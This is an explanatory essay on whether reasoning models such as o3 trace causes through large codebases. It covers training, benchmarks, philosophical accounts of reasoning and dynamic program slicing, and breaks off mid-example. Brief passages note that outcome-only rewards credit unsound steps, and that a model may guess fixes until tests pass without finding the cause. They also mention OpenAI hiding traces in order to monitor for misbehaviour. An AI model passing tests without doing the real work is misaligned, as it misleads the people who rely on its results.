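# Do reasoning models such as o3 reason more deeply through large codebases, and what does "reasoning" mean for a language model?

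## Reasoning models, codebases and the claim about o3

A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write out long intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, in September 2024 and its successor o3 in April 2025. Programmers who tried o3 on their own projects soon reported that it could follow a chain of causes through code where earlier models had failed. That claim conflates what o3 accomplishes with how it does so, and the two need different evidence.

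### Tokens, forward passes and the context window

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. To produce each token, the computer runs all the text so far through the network's layers once, which is called a forward pass, and gets a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. The number of layers is fixed, so a hard token goes through no more of them than an easy one. The only new information carried from one pass to the next is the token just produced. The computer also stores calculations on the earlier tokens, but it could redo these from the text.

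So it matters how much a model writes before it answers. After 5,000 tokens of working, the network has run 5,000 more times than it would have for an immediate reply, and each run could use the intermediate results already written. The text written before the answer is usually called the chain of thought, or the trace. The programmer Armin Ronacher looked at models with published weights and concluded in *What Is Reasoning* (2026) that traces "really are just text", which the model writes into a scratchpad before the final answer. Special markers separate the two, so that a chat program can hide the trace and display the answer.

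The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. It was 200,000 tokens for o3 and a million for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same spring. Programmers at the time estimated that a million tokens held about 50,000 lines of code, or 20 tokens a line. At that rate, o3 could hold about 10,000 lines, minus the room its own trace took up. In its developer guide, *Reasoning models*, OpenAI puts the trace at anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and advises newcomers to keep at least 25,000 tokens, an eighth of o3's window, free for the trace and answer together.

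### How o1 and o3 differ from GPT-4o

GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before o1, is the same general kind of network. It will write out steps if a user asks, but otherwise it mostly starts on the answer. The training changed with o1. In this sort of reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, each a trace followed by an answer, so nobody has to write the traces by hand. A program scores the result, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or by running tests on a piece of code. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights to make the tokens in high-scoring attempts more probable.

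OpenAI has published only an outline of its own version, without the problems or the scoring rules. In its o1 announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reports that the model learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck. The simple scheme above scores only the answer, so every step in a trace that leads to a right answer gets credit, whether or not the step is sound. OpenAI chose not to train users' preferences or its own policies into the trace because it hoped to check an unaltered trace for signs of misbehaviour.

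The gains were large on problems that fit on a page. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, GPT-4o had a rating of 808, at the 11th percentile of human competitors, while o1 had a rating of 1,673, at the 89th percentile. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students, GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems in a single attempt and o1 solved 74%. Accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think per question. Other laboratories trained models of the same type. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, lists DeepSeek's R1, Qwen's QwQ, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside OpenAI's models.

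OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on April 16, 2025. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company put about ten times more computation into reinforcement learning and into thinking time, and that performance kept improving. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to teach the models when to use tools, such as web search or a Python interpreter, while working through a problem. Outside experts who graded answers to difficult real-world tasks found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1, with programming among its best areas. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, considered tool use within the chain of thought the most interesting new ability, since earlier models could use tools only outside it.

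The system card published with the release (OpenAI, 2025) gives o3's results on whole repositories, from tests that OpenAI had already run on earlier models. One test measured whether models could reproduce changes that OpenAI staff had made to the company's internal code. Each model started with the repository as it was before the change and a written description of the task, and hidden tests graded the result. The release candidate of o3 passed 44% of the time and o4-mini 39%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from public Python projects, a version of o3 without the usual refusals reached 71%, higher than any model OpenAI had launched before.

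Those scores partly reflect how each model was run. OpenAI had tested models older than o3-mini on SWE-bench with a fixed procedure called Agentless, while o3 worked in an in-house set-up designed for repeated editing and debugging. On the internal code changes, OpenAI suspected that o3-mini did badly because it followed instructions poorly and got the format of tool calls wrong, which has little to do with depth of thought. The order reversed in the part of SWE-Lancer where a model reads several proposed fixes for the same issue and picks the best, with o1 earning more than o3. That task tests more directly than most whether a model can identify the cause of a bug. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's weak result there largely to its naming the wrong root cause.

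### The hidden trace, and what came after o3

Users of o3 never saw its raw chain of thought. OpenAI had decided with o1 to hide it and show summaries written by a model instead, citing user experience, competitive advantage and its plans for monitoring. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025), states that users see the reasoning tokens of o3 and o4-mini only in summarized form. In one of the guide's examples, o4-mini used 148 output tokens to answer a request for a joke, and 128 of them were hidden. Programmers complained about this from the start, and Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called it frustrating to pay for tokens one cannot read. More important for this question, anyone outside OpenAI who says that o3 "reasoned its way" to a bug is relying on the answer, the tool calls and a summary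 of the reasoning.

As of December 2026, o3 is nearly retired. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* reported that it would leave ChatGPT on August 26, and it has since left. OpenAI's list of retirements gives December 11 as the date o3 leaves the API, with GPT-6.1 Sol as the recommended replacement. OpenAI began releasing the GPT-5 series in August 2025 and followed it with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, as Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. Its current models, both released in November, are GPT-6.2 Astra, for the hardest projects, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, found that Astra scored a little below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks. The claim started with o3, which is now a poor guide to what current models can do.

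### Why a large codebase is hard to follow

A codebase, or repository, is all the source files of a program. When the program runs, execution can jump between files rather than going through them in order. A line in one file may call a function in a second, which calls a function in a third, so a reader may have to open all three to know what that line does.

Function calls are visible in the code, but dependencies through shared state often are not. If two distant parts of a program read and write the same data, either one can break the other even though neither mentions the other. With inheritance, a class can take over functions from a parent class and replace some of them, so the same written call can run different code depending on which object it is made on when the program runs. Configuration moves part of the program's behaviour out of the code and into settings that may differ between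 a developer's laptop and the live server. When several threads run at once, the order of their steps is not fixed. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and perhaps only a handful of those trigger the fault.

In a codebase, a causal chain is the sequence of calls and state changes that leads from a fault in one place to a symptom in another. The cause is indirect when the code where the symptom appears is correct and the fault is elsewhere.

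*ChatGPT o3 is the Real Deal*, a post from late April 2025, describes a small real case. Its author, Pavel Panchekha, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, had o3 build a program verifier, a project he had designed for a graduate class. The verifier starts with a condition that should hold at the end of a program and works backwards to compute what must be true at the start. For an assignment, it replaces the variable in the condition with the assigned expression. For an if-statement, it works backwards through each branch separately, starting both times from the same condition.

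The substitution function that o3 wrote changed the original condition instead of a copy. For example, a program for absolute values sets y to x when x is above zero and to −x otherwise, and should end with y ≥ 0. Processing the first branch correctly turns y ≥ 0 into x ≥ 0, but it also overwrites the original condition. The second branch therefore starts from x ≥ 0, which has no y to replace, so the result stays x ≥ 0 when it should be −x ≥ 0. The verifier then requires x to be at least zero in exactly the case where x is zero or below, and rejects a correct program. The fault is hard to find by reading the code for if-statements, because it is in the substitution function. It also does no harm in a plain sequence of assignments, where the verifier uses each condition only once.

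Panchekha writes that o3 could not solve this bug and that he had to help. The project was a few hundred lines long, nearly all written by o3, and would have fit into its context window many times over, so the amount of code did not cause the failure.

### What programmers claimed in 2025

*What role does LLM reasoning play for software tasks?* (2025), published on February 18, two months before o3, was more cautious about reasoning models. The note, part of a series by technologists at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, granted that debugging looked like an excellent use for a chain of thought, since each step depends on the result of the one before. Its example was a log entry about a duplicate email address in a database. A programmer might first suspect the code that validates addresses, look it up, and use what they found to decide what to check next. According to the note, the reasoning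 models of the day apparently could not look anything up while they were thinking, so they had to reason about whatever the user had pasted in. The note also reports finding no case where o1 did noticeably better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, in an editor that was good at supplying the relevant code.

The point about tools stopped applying in April, when o3 was released with the ability to use tools within its chain of thought. About a week later Willison, posting on the forum Hacker News as simonw, wrote that the new models were "shockingly good" at digging through large amounts of messy code. He added that, as reasoning models, they were much better suited to "following the chain of a program" to the source of an obscure bug. He named o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode and Gemini 2.5, and also praised their long context windows.

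Another commenter objected that 50,000 lines is only a medium-sized program. Willison agreed and described how he works around the limit. He pastes in only the relevant code, gives the model a search tool, or provides the names and descriptions of functions without their contents. A third programmer in the thread, tptacek, worked on one codebase of 80,000 lines and another of 300,000. At 20 tokens a line, the larger would fill o3's context window thirty times. He had the model first find the relevant part of the code, then trace a request through its layers, and he read the code himself between these stages. In all of these methods, a person or a tool does part of the tracing before the model starts on the rest.

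Panchekha was enthusiastic about o3's advice on improving code. He had been a sceptic, and had mostly given up on the coding tool Cursor because it got lost in large codebases. When he asked o3 to rewrite old code, he got "different code that I don't understand", but he found its suggestions more useful. It gave him ten for tidying up a colleague's file, of which he tried about five and kept three. For two performance-sensitive files of his own, one of them over a thousand lines long, it produced five or six ideas. Two struck him as excellent, though the one he tried brought no speed-up. His experience is good evidence that o3 could read a long file and say something useful about it, but weak evidence about large codebases, since he gave it only one or two files at a time. He had also never had access to o1, so he couldn't compare the two models. Within weeks, a security researcher used o3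 to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel.

### Three claims in one

People who say that o3 reasons more deeply through code usually mean that newer models succeed more often, that they follow longer causal chains, and that they do it by reasoning. The first claim could be true without the second, and the second without the third.

Success is the easiest to check but the weakest evidence of depth. OpenAI entered a version of o1, with extra training in programming, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Under contest rules, with 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal line. The higher score came from more attempts rather than deeper thinking. Something similar can happen in a repository. In *Scientific Debugging*, ezyang contrasts a programmer who checks assumptions one by one with a model that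 guesses at a fix, reruns the tests and guesses again. If one of the guesses passes, the score goes up even though the model hasn't traced the cause of the bug.

A test of whether newer models follow longer chains would have to vary the distance between fault and symptom and keep everything else the same. A higher average score isn't enough, because a model could get one by making fewer mistakes on the short chains that older models could already follow. Models can still fail on short chains. The one in Panchekha's verifier ran through two or three functions, and a model that had just written the whole program failed to follow it.

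Even if the chains do get longer, reasoning is only one possible explanation. Both the tools and the training changed between GPT-4o and o3, and the model may have seen a public codebase, or discussion of its bugs, in its training data. OpenAI reported that results on SWE-bench improved by about 3%, with the same prompt and set-up, when developers passed o3-type models their earlier reasoning tokens back after each tool call. So the hidden text is of some use to the model that wrote it. Whether that use counts as reasoning depends on how the word is defined, and researchers who study these models disagree about that.

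## What people mean when they say a language model reasons

Two test cases help distinguish the definitions. The philosopher Ned Block proposed one in 1981 as a counterexample to the Turing test, which credits a machine with intelligence if it can converse like a person. Block's machine stores a table of every possible exchange, with a sensible reply to each. It looks up the conversation so far and prints the matching reply. A definition of reasoning that includes this machine is probably wrong, because any thinking behind the replies took place before the machine was switched on. Language models are different, as Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, since they produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorize only a limited amount.

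In the other case, an ordinary one, a user pastes in an error message and a few files from a public project, and the model correctly names the faulty function because its training data contained both the bug report and the fix. That is enough for a programmer who only wants the bug gone, but one who wants to know whether the model could do the same on private code, where nobody has published the fix, has learned almost nothing.

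### Judging by performance

Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, sets a deliberately low bar for reasoning. The system must regularly draw reasonably good inferences across a wide range of the domains people reason about, such as causation, agency, logic and mathematics, and it must do so by more than "pure memorization or its near equivalent". In one example, somebody puts an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. Asked what would happen, ChatGPT worked out which way the table would tilt and that gravity would move the roll towards the lower side.

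The best argument for this view is that there isn't enough text in the world for a model to have seen every question together with its answer. Even when a model repeats a text it remembers, it had to pick that text out of all the others, which Rothschild considers an extraordinarily hard inference problem. The only exception is when the prompt and reply appeared in the training data as a single sequence.

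That exception fits Block's machine exactly, so the machine meets the first condition but fails the second. The remembered bug fix is harder to classify. If the user's message repeats the public bug report word for word, the model is copying. More often the user describes the fault in different words, and the model has to recognize which of the many fixes in its memory applies. That is inference by Rothschild's standard, and perhaps it is, but the model infers only which old bug this one resembles and doesn't follow the code from the symptom to the fault. People who say that o3 reasons through a codebase mean more than that. In another respect the definition is too strict for this purpose, because a model that was excellent at code but very poor at everything else would fail it.

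The main objection concerns the words "near equivalent". Millière and Buckner describe a sceptic who accepts that models don't recite, but thinks they interpolate, meaning that they do well on problems close to the ones in their training data and badly on problems far from them. The two sides disagree about whether interpolation is a near equivalent of memorization or a modest kind of reasoning, and good answers on familiar kinds of problem won't settle it.

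Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, are more permissive still. They understand reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and they hold that it can be "purely behavioral". On this view, a model that reaches the answer by imitating a person thinking out loud is reasoning, whether or not it understands anything. Their main argument is that these models can use their own output. A model can write a step, find a mistake in it and try something else, whereas a parrot learns nothing from what it has just said. Kempt and Lavie add that people often apply a method they copied from others, with little idea why it works, and that this is still reasoning. They concede that simulated reasoning is brittle, because one wrong step can carry through to the answer and the model lacks the common sense that might have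 caught it.

But Block's table would show plenty of such behaviour, since its replies could include long worked solutions with false starts and corrections. Kempt and Lavie can exclude it only by relying on the word "own", because the intellectual capacity belongs to whoever wrote the replies. Applying that word requires looking at how the replies are produced, so the test is no longer purely behavioural. The remembered fix raises the same problem. The model solved the user's problem and told the user something new, but everything in the answer was already on the web.

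### Reasoning as search

A definition that looks at the process avoids some of this. For Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, reasoning is a search for a connection between the concepts in the input and the concepts in the output, by way of a chain of intermediate concepts. They write the search as

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁)

Here x is the question, each s is a state, meaning what the system has worked out so far, and each f is a step that turns one state into the next. The system chooses each step based on the state it has just reached. The stopping test H(x, s) equals 1 when the system has reached the goal, and k is the smallest number for which H(x, sₖ) = 1. The number of steps therefore depends on what the system finds along the way, so a procedure that always takes five steps doesn't meet the definition.

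Debugging fits this description well. In the Thoughtworks example of a duplicate email address, x is the log entry and the first state might be a suspicion about the code that validates addresses. If that code checks for duplicates properly, the next step is to look for another way an address can reach the database. If it doesn't, the search may be over. A bug of this sort can take three steps or thirty, and the programmer can't tell beforehand which.

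Nwadike and colleagues find the same idea in John Locke, who wrote that when the mind can't compare two ideas directly, it has to connect them "by the intervention of other ideas". They also care about the number of steps because a single forward pass has a fixed depth and so can't carry out a search of arbitrary length. For this reason, they want evaluators to examine the written steps as well as the answers.

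They separate reasoning from two simpler ways to get a right answer. Memorization is the near-exact reproduction of a token sequence, and it fails when the wording changes more than slightly. Comprehension, as they use the word, is an association between tokens that survives paraphrase. In one of their examples, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and one option for where he might go is "populated areas". The link between "people" and "populated" is enough to choose it correctly. Their example of reasoning is to find the flaw in a report that says a special education program helped children aged three to five and concludes that a similar program would help all children. The solver has to consider several readings of the argument and see that many of the children studied might have had some other education before.

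The same question can require reasoning, comprehension or only memorization, depending on the training data, and the answer looks the same in each case. A model that has seen three school maths problems of some type may have to reason through the fourth. A model that has seen ten thousand may only need to comprehend the next one, and if that exact problem was in the training data, the model can answer from memory.

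When a model remembers a bug fix, reproducing the published fix is memorization, and recognizing the bug under a new description is comprehension. Neither is reasoning, and I expect most programmers would agree.

Block's machine is harder to exclude than it looks. Nwadike and colleagues count looking up a file on a disk as search. Suppose the rows of Block's table are in alphabetical order, and the machine finds the right one the way a person finds a word in a dictionary, opening it in the middle and then moving forwards or back. Each jump depends on the last comparison, and the machine stops when the row matches, so it satisfies the formula exactly. Only the definition in words excludes it, because the halfway points in an alphabetical list aren't concepts that connect a question with its answer. That exclusion depends on what "concept" means, which is about as hard to define as "reasoning".

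A search can also satisfy the formula even if every step is wrong, so Nwadike and colleagues ask separately whether the steps are valid and whether they reflect the computation behind the answer. But the definition seems too strict about easy cases. Someone who knows that it rained, and that rain makes the streets wet, can conclude that the streets are wet with hardly any search, and philosophers treat this as a standard example of inference.

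### Stability, and the argument from Markov chains

In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) starts from the ordinary idea that reasoning means thinking logically and systematically, and asks what that would mean for a language model. The model is a function κ, which Højer calls a kernel. It takes the text so far, x, and gives a probability for every possible next token. Højer states two conditions on this kernel.

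One condition concerns changes that preserve the logic of a text, such as renaming a variable everywhere in a program. For every such change t,

TV(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of tokens. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they share no tokens. Suppose a model asked to name the faulty line gives the right one a probability of 90%, but only 60% after somebody renames the variables. The distance is then at least 0.3, and so is ε.

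The other condition concerns rules of logic such as modus ponens, which leads from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". Whenever a rule leads from premises x to a conclusion y, the model should satisfy

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

A perfectly logical model would have ε and δ equal to zero.

The conditions are useful because anyone with access to a model's probabilities can measure them, and researchers have run many similar experiments on changed problems. Testing for these conditions would expose the remembered bug fix if the model's recall depended on the names in the original code. But a model that gives the published fix even when every name is changed is perfectly stable. To catch it, one has to change the code so that the old fix is wrong and see whether the answer changes too. Block's table would even score zero on both ε and δ, which no human could, because whoever fills it in can give equivalent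 questions the same reply and make every valid conclusion certain.

Højer doesn't regard a good score as reasoning either, and thinks it would show only that the kernel is stable. Højer argues that a language model is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present state, because the model has a finite vocabulary and a finite context window, and its next token depends only on what is in the window. Training fits this chain to the statistics of the training text without enforcing the rules of logic, so in this view any logic in the output is a regularity of the data. Højer concludes that researchers should replace "reasoning" with "inference", in the statistician's sense of generalizing from a sample.

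A language model is a Markov chain, but very little follows from that. Calling it a Markov chain means only that some rule, which could be anything, leads from each possible window of text to probabilities for the next token. With 100,000 different tokens and a window of 200,000 tokens, the number of possible full windows is a one followed by a million zeros.

Any computer with finite memory that runs without new input is also a Markov chain. The contents of its memory and processor at one tick of the clock determine their contents at the next, whatever happened earlier. With n bits there are at most 2ⁿ states, and every transition has a probability of 0 or 1. A computer running a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from axioms by fixed logical rules, is still a Markov chain, and it applies modus ponens correctly every time. So calling a language model a Markov chain doesn't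 show that it lacks an explicit logical mechanism.

The remaining point, about training, is a better one. Programmers put the rules into a theorem prover, but nothing guarantees that a language model will be consistent, which matters to anyone who relies on its answers. Still, a model may have learned a rule that nobody programmed into it. Millière and Buckner call it a "redescription fallacy" to infer that a model only predicts tokens because it learned by predicting them. Models such as o3 have also gone through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. People aren't guaranteed to be consistent either. They accept invalid arguments more readily when the conclusion is believable, and Lampinen and colleagues found the same bias in language models.

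### Whether someone has to see the point

Some philosophers think that this leaves out the reasoner. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes waking up and remembering that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet. To distinguish this from one thought merely setting off another, he proposes the taking condition, under which a person infers something only if he takes his premises to support it and believes it for that reason. McHugh and Way (2016) quote and attack this condition in *Against the Taking Condition*.

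The best argument for the condition comes from an example in Boghossian's *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018). Every time a depressed man thinks "I am having so much fun", he goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The second thought depends on the content of the first, but he hasn't inferred it. Having fun isn't his reason for believing in the suffering, and nobody could accuse him of arguing badly. When people infer something, they base a belief on a reason, which can be good or bad, and they are responsible for how well they reason. For Boghossian, this immediately rules out "machine inferences", since we don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning. At best we might hold their designers, builders or users responsible.

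Under the taking condition, neither Block's machine nor any language model infers. A model that traces a fault correctly through ten files fails the condition, just like a model that recalls a bug fix. The condition is therefore of little use for comparing o3 with GPT-4o, whatever its merits in epistemology, because both fail it for the same reason.

It also faces a problem that is much older than computers. In 1895 Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, had a tortoise accept two premises:

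- (A) Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same.

The Tortoise then challenges Achilles to make him accept Z, that the two sides are equal. Achilles replies that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts this and has Achilles write it down as another premise, C, but then asks why he must accept Z given A, B and C. Achilles has to add D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on. When the narrator returns some months later, they have written down a thousand and one steps. If appreciating that the premises support the conclusion means adding a premise, nobody ever reaches a conclusion.

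Boghossian thinks he can stop the regress. In basic cases, he argues, a thinker doesn't need to infer that the premises support the conclusion, because it strikes the thinker that they do. The thinker can then act on this impression without a further inference, just as a tennis player's intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left can guide the stroke without any inference. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, doubts that the tennis example is free of inference. The player hits a backhand partly because he believes that the ball is coming to his left, and combining that belief with the intention has the form of an inference, even if it happens too fast for conscious thought.

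McHugh and Way have a different worry about where the taking comes from. The belief that fingerprints on the weapon support the conclusion that the butler did it seems to be inferred from a more general principle about fingerprints, so the taking would itself depend on an earlier inference. They also find no good enough reason to accept the condition despite its problems. Its supporters point out that it would be odd to infer from a horoscope that you will pass a test while judging that horoscopes support no such thing. McHugh and Way reply that a weaker condition could explain this, namely that a person who infers must not take the premises to *fail* to support the conclusion.

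When the front door opens, a toddler may say "Dada!" and a dog may fetch a ball to play. Smithies argues that both know who is at the door, that they could hardly know it except by inference, and that neither has a concept of support. We don't hold them responsible for their beliefs, but we don't hold them responsible for their actions either, and they still act for reasons. Wright (2012), who commented on an early version of Boghossian's paper, concluded that the taking condition should be dropped.

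McHugh and Way, like Smithies, treat inference as something a whole person or animal does with its beliefs, and they don't argue that machines can do it. Dropping the taking condition removes one objection to saying that language models reason, but whether the models have beliefs at all remains an open question. Millière and Buckner note that a model's answers can vary from one prompt to another, which is some evidence against stable beliefs.

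### Built-in rules or mere association

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, have another answer to the Tortoise. The thinker doesn't have to believe the rule, because the rule is part of how the thinker's mind works. They call a move from state A to state B a bare inferential transition when it meets three conditions:

- A and B have a sentence-like structure, with distinct parts.
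- A rule built into the system leads from A to B because of that structure.
- No intervening factor is responsible for the move.

A rule is built into a system if, barring breakdowns, whenever the system forms a representation that fits the rule's "if" part, it goes on to form one that fits the "then" part. The regress doesn't start because the rule never has to be one of the premises.

They cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues as evidence that people make such moves without noticing. Participants saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds and then p for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice it. This made q easier to process. Flashing q instead did not make p easier to process, as it probably would have if participants had merely associated the two.

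The rule has to be a logical one, which works whatever the sentences are about. A system with a fixed routine that leads from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" follows a rule, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum deny that it infers anything. Block's machine consists entirely of such routines, one for each row of its table. This may be the best explanation of why the table doesn't reason, and it also applies to the remembered bug fix, which links one symptom to one repair.

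There is some evidence that networks can learn the more general kind of rule. Millière and Buckner describe work by Wu and colleagues, who trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on short programs that set variables equal to other variables. For example, a program might set a = 7, b = a and c = b, and the network would have to give the value of c. Following such a chain is a small version of tracing a cause through code. Early in training, the network relied on shallow shortcuts, but it later developed a mechanism that followed the assignments step by step, regardless of the names and values. The researchers established this by altering the network's internal states and observing the effect.

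That network was trained only on these programs, and a model trained on all kinds of text may be messier. Kim and colleagues found a circuit in language models that solves syllogisms whatever their subject, but knowledge of the world stored elsewhere in the network can override it. It is also unclear whether the internal states have the sentence-like structure that the definition requires. Buckner has argued that this requirement is too strict, since animals can infer by judging how similar a situation is to earlier ones. One of his examples is a group of lions that learned to attack giraffes only when the giraffes were stuck in a sandy riverbed.

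In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reach the opposite conclusion, that if language models think at all, they probably only associate. They assume for the sake of argument that the models have mental states about the world. They use a test from psychology, where conditioning can change an association but reasons cannot. For example, someone who was sick after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, will still feel queasy at the smell even after learning that somebody had poisoned that serving.

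Gottlieb and colleagues then describe ways to change what a model does. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" predicts "furiously" after "sleep". If it is then trained on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, that link fades. They compare this to a dog that stops salivating at a bell once the bell no longer brings food. When human raters give low scores to replies such as "that's a stupid question", the effect is like a shock collar's. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, doesn't act on any particular transition.

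Gottlieb and colleagues argue that even in conversation, a model doesn't respond to reasons. If a user tells a model that Baltimore is not in Texas, the model may stop calling it the capital of Texas, which looks like a response to a reason. But they argue that a model's beliefs, if it had any, would be in its weights, which don't change during a chat. So nothing the user types can become a belief, and something the model doesn't believe can't be its reason for anything.

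This is the weakest part of the argument, because Gottlieb and colleagues decide where the beliefs must be before considering what the text in the context window does. A person who can no longer form lasting memories can still read a log file and give up a hypothesis because of it. Similarly, a model that is debugging gets nearly all its evidence from the code and test results in its context window. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves grant that learning a pattern from examples in a prompt doesn't look much like association.

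Even so, they are right to be wary of chat as evidence. Block's machine would also take back its claim about Baltimore, because its table has a row for that conversation too. A sensible change of answer therefore doesn't show that a system reasoned, and experiments like the one on variable assignments give better evidence of what happens between the prompt and the answer. A failure to change the answer is more informative. If the user shows that this copy of the project already contains the published fix and the model keeps recommending it, the model's link between symptom and repair is persisting despite contrary evidence, much like the nausea.

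### What would count as evidence

Each account calls for a different investigation of the same bug.

| Account | Evidence that a model reasoned to the cause | Evidence that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Good inference across domains (Rothschild) | Sound diagnoses of unpublished bugs, and sound answers on many other subjects | The prompt and the answer occur together in the training data |
| Simulated reasoning (Kempt and Lavie) | The model solves the bug by working through it and corrects wrong guesses on the way | The written working contributes nothing to the solution |
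| Adaptive search (Nwadike and colleagues) | The steps and their number vary with what the model finds in the code | The model recalls the answer, or runs through the same fixed steps for every bug |
| Logical stability (Højer's conditions) | The diagnosis survives renaming and rewording (for Højer, still only "inference") | The diagnosis changes when only the names do |
| Taking condition (Boghossian) | The model takes the code to support its diagnosis, concludes for that reason and is responsible for the result; no coding test could show this | Nobody can hold the model responsible for its reasoning |
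| Built-in logical rules (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum) | Interventions inside the network reveal a general mechanism that works on the structure of the code, whatever the names | The network has a separate stored link for each familiar bug |
| Association or inference (Gottlieb and colleagues) | Reasons change the diagnosis directly, which in their view a chat cannot show | Only further training changes the diagnosis |

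## How to measure depth of reasoning in code

To show that one model follows a longer causal chain than another, we need a way to measure the chain. Program size is a poor measure because most lines have nothing to do with any particular fault. Since around 1980, programmers have had a technique called slicing, which picks out only the lines that affect one result.

### Slicing a program

A static slice contains every statement that could affect a chosen variable at a chosen line, for any input. In a tangled program, that may be nearly all of the code. Agrawal and Horgan (1990), in *Dynamic Program Slicing*, argued that debugging calls for a dynamic slice, which contains only the statements that did affect the value in one particular run. They point out that when a friend asks for help with a bug, you first want to know which input triggered it.

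Their first example is a short program that reads a number X and sets Y by one of three formulas, depending on whether X is negative, zero or positive. The static slice for the final value of Y has six statements, including all three formulas. For a run with X = −1, the dynamic slice has three statements, which read X, test whether it is negative, and apply the first formula. If Y is wrong in that run, either that formula or the test is at fault.

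A slicer records the run, then starts at the wrong value and follows two kinds of link backwards until none are left. A data dependence links a statement that uses a value to the statement that set it. A control dependence links a statement to the test whose result caused it to run.

Loops make this harder, since the same line can run many times with different effects. Agrawal and Horgan give an example in which a loop sets Y with one statement in the first iteration and with another in the second. A slicer that keeps a single entry for each line will include both statements, although only the later one affected the last value the program printed. An accurate slice requires a separate entry for each time a line runs.

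The bug may also be missing code, such as an absent if-statement. No slicer can display missing code, but Agrawal and Horgan argue that a programmer can notice the omission only after finding the slice.

*Fault Localization Should Use Slices* (Soremekun, Böhme and Zeller) found that programmers who follow dynamic dependencies back from a failing output reach the fault much sooner than those who inspect lines that tend to run when the program fails. Repair tools built on language models have made little use of this method so far. One that does, *CausalRepair* (2026), filters out code irrelevant to the failure before giving the rest to the model, so the model has less tracing to do.

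### A worked example in three files

The following shop program gives members 10% off. I have left out the import lines and numbered the rest in one sequence.

```
shop.py
 1  def checkout(prices, member):
 2      print("Items:", len(prices))
 3      bill = total(prices, member)
 4      print("To pay:", bill)

cart.py
 5  def total(prices, member):
 6      discount = discount_for(member)
 7      result = 0
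 8      for price in prices:
 9          result = result + net(price, discount)
10      return result

11  def net(price, discount):
12      return price - discount

rules.py
13  MEMBER_PERCENT = 10
14  GUEST_PERCENT = 0

15  def discount_for(member):
16      if member:
17          return MEMBER_PERCENT
18      return GUEST_PERCENT
```

A member buys four things for 50, 20, 20 and 10 euros. The bill should be 90 euros, but the program prints 60.

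The wrong number on line 4 is the value of `bill`, which line 3 got by calling `total`. That function returned `result`, which line 9 built up over four rounds of the loop on line 8 by adding 40, 10, 10 and 0. Line 12 calculated each of these amounts by subtracting a discount of 10. Line 6 got that discount from line 17, which ran because the customer passed the membership test on line 16. Line 17 read the 10 from line 13, where the name shows that it is a percentage. So line 12 is wrong, because it subtracts 10 euros instead of 10%.

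You can't spot this fault by reading `cart.py` alone, since a shop could well give discounts in euros. The fault also doesn't change the result when a member buys a single item for 100 euros, because both calculations then give 90.

The dynamic slice consists of lines 3, 4, 6 to 10, 12, 13, 16 and 17, not counting lines that only name a function. A static slice would also include lines 14 and 18, which matter only for guests. Neither slice includes line 2, which only prints the number of items.

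Li, Su and Lyu (2026), in *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, derive three numbers from a slice of this kind.

- Reading load is the number of lines in all the functions that the slice touches. Li and colleagues count whole functions because a reader needs the surrounding lines to understand the relevant ones. Here `checkout` has 4 lines, `total` 6, `net` 2 and `discount_for` 4, so the reading load is 16.
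- Simulation depth is the number of times that lines in the slice ran. Lines 8, 9 and 12 ran four times each, once for every price, and lines 3, 4, 6, 7, 10, 16 and 17 ran once each. That makes 12 + 7 = 19.
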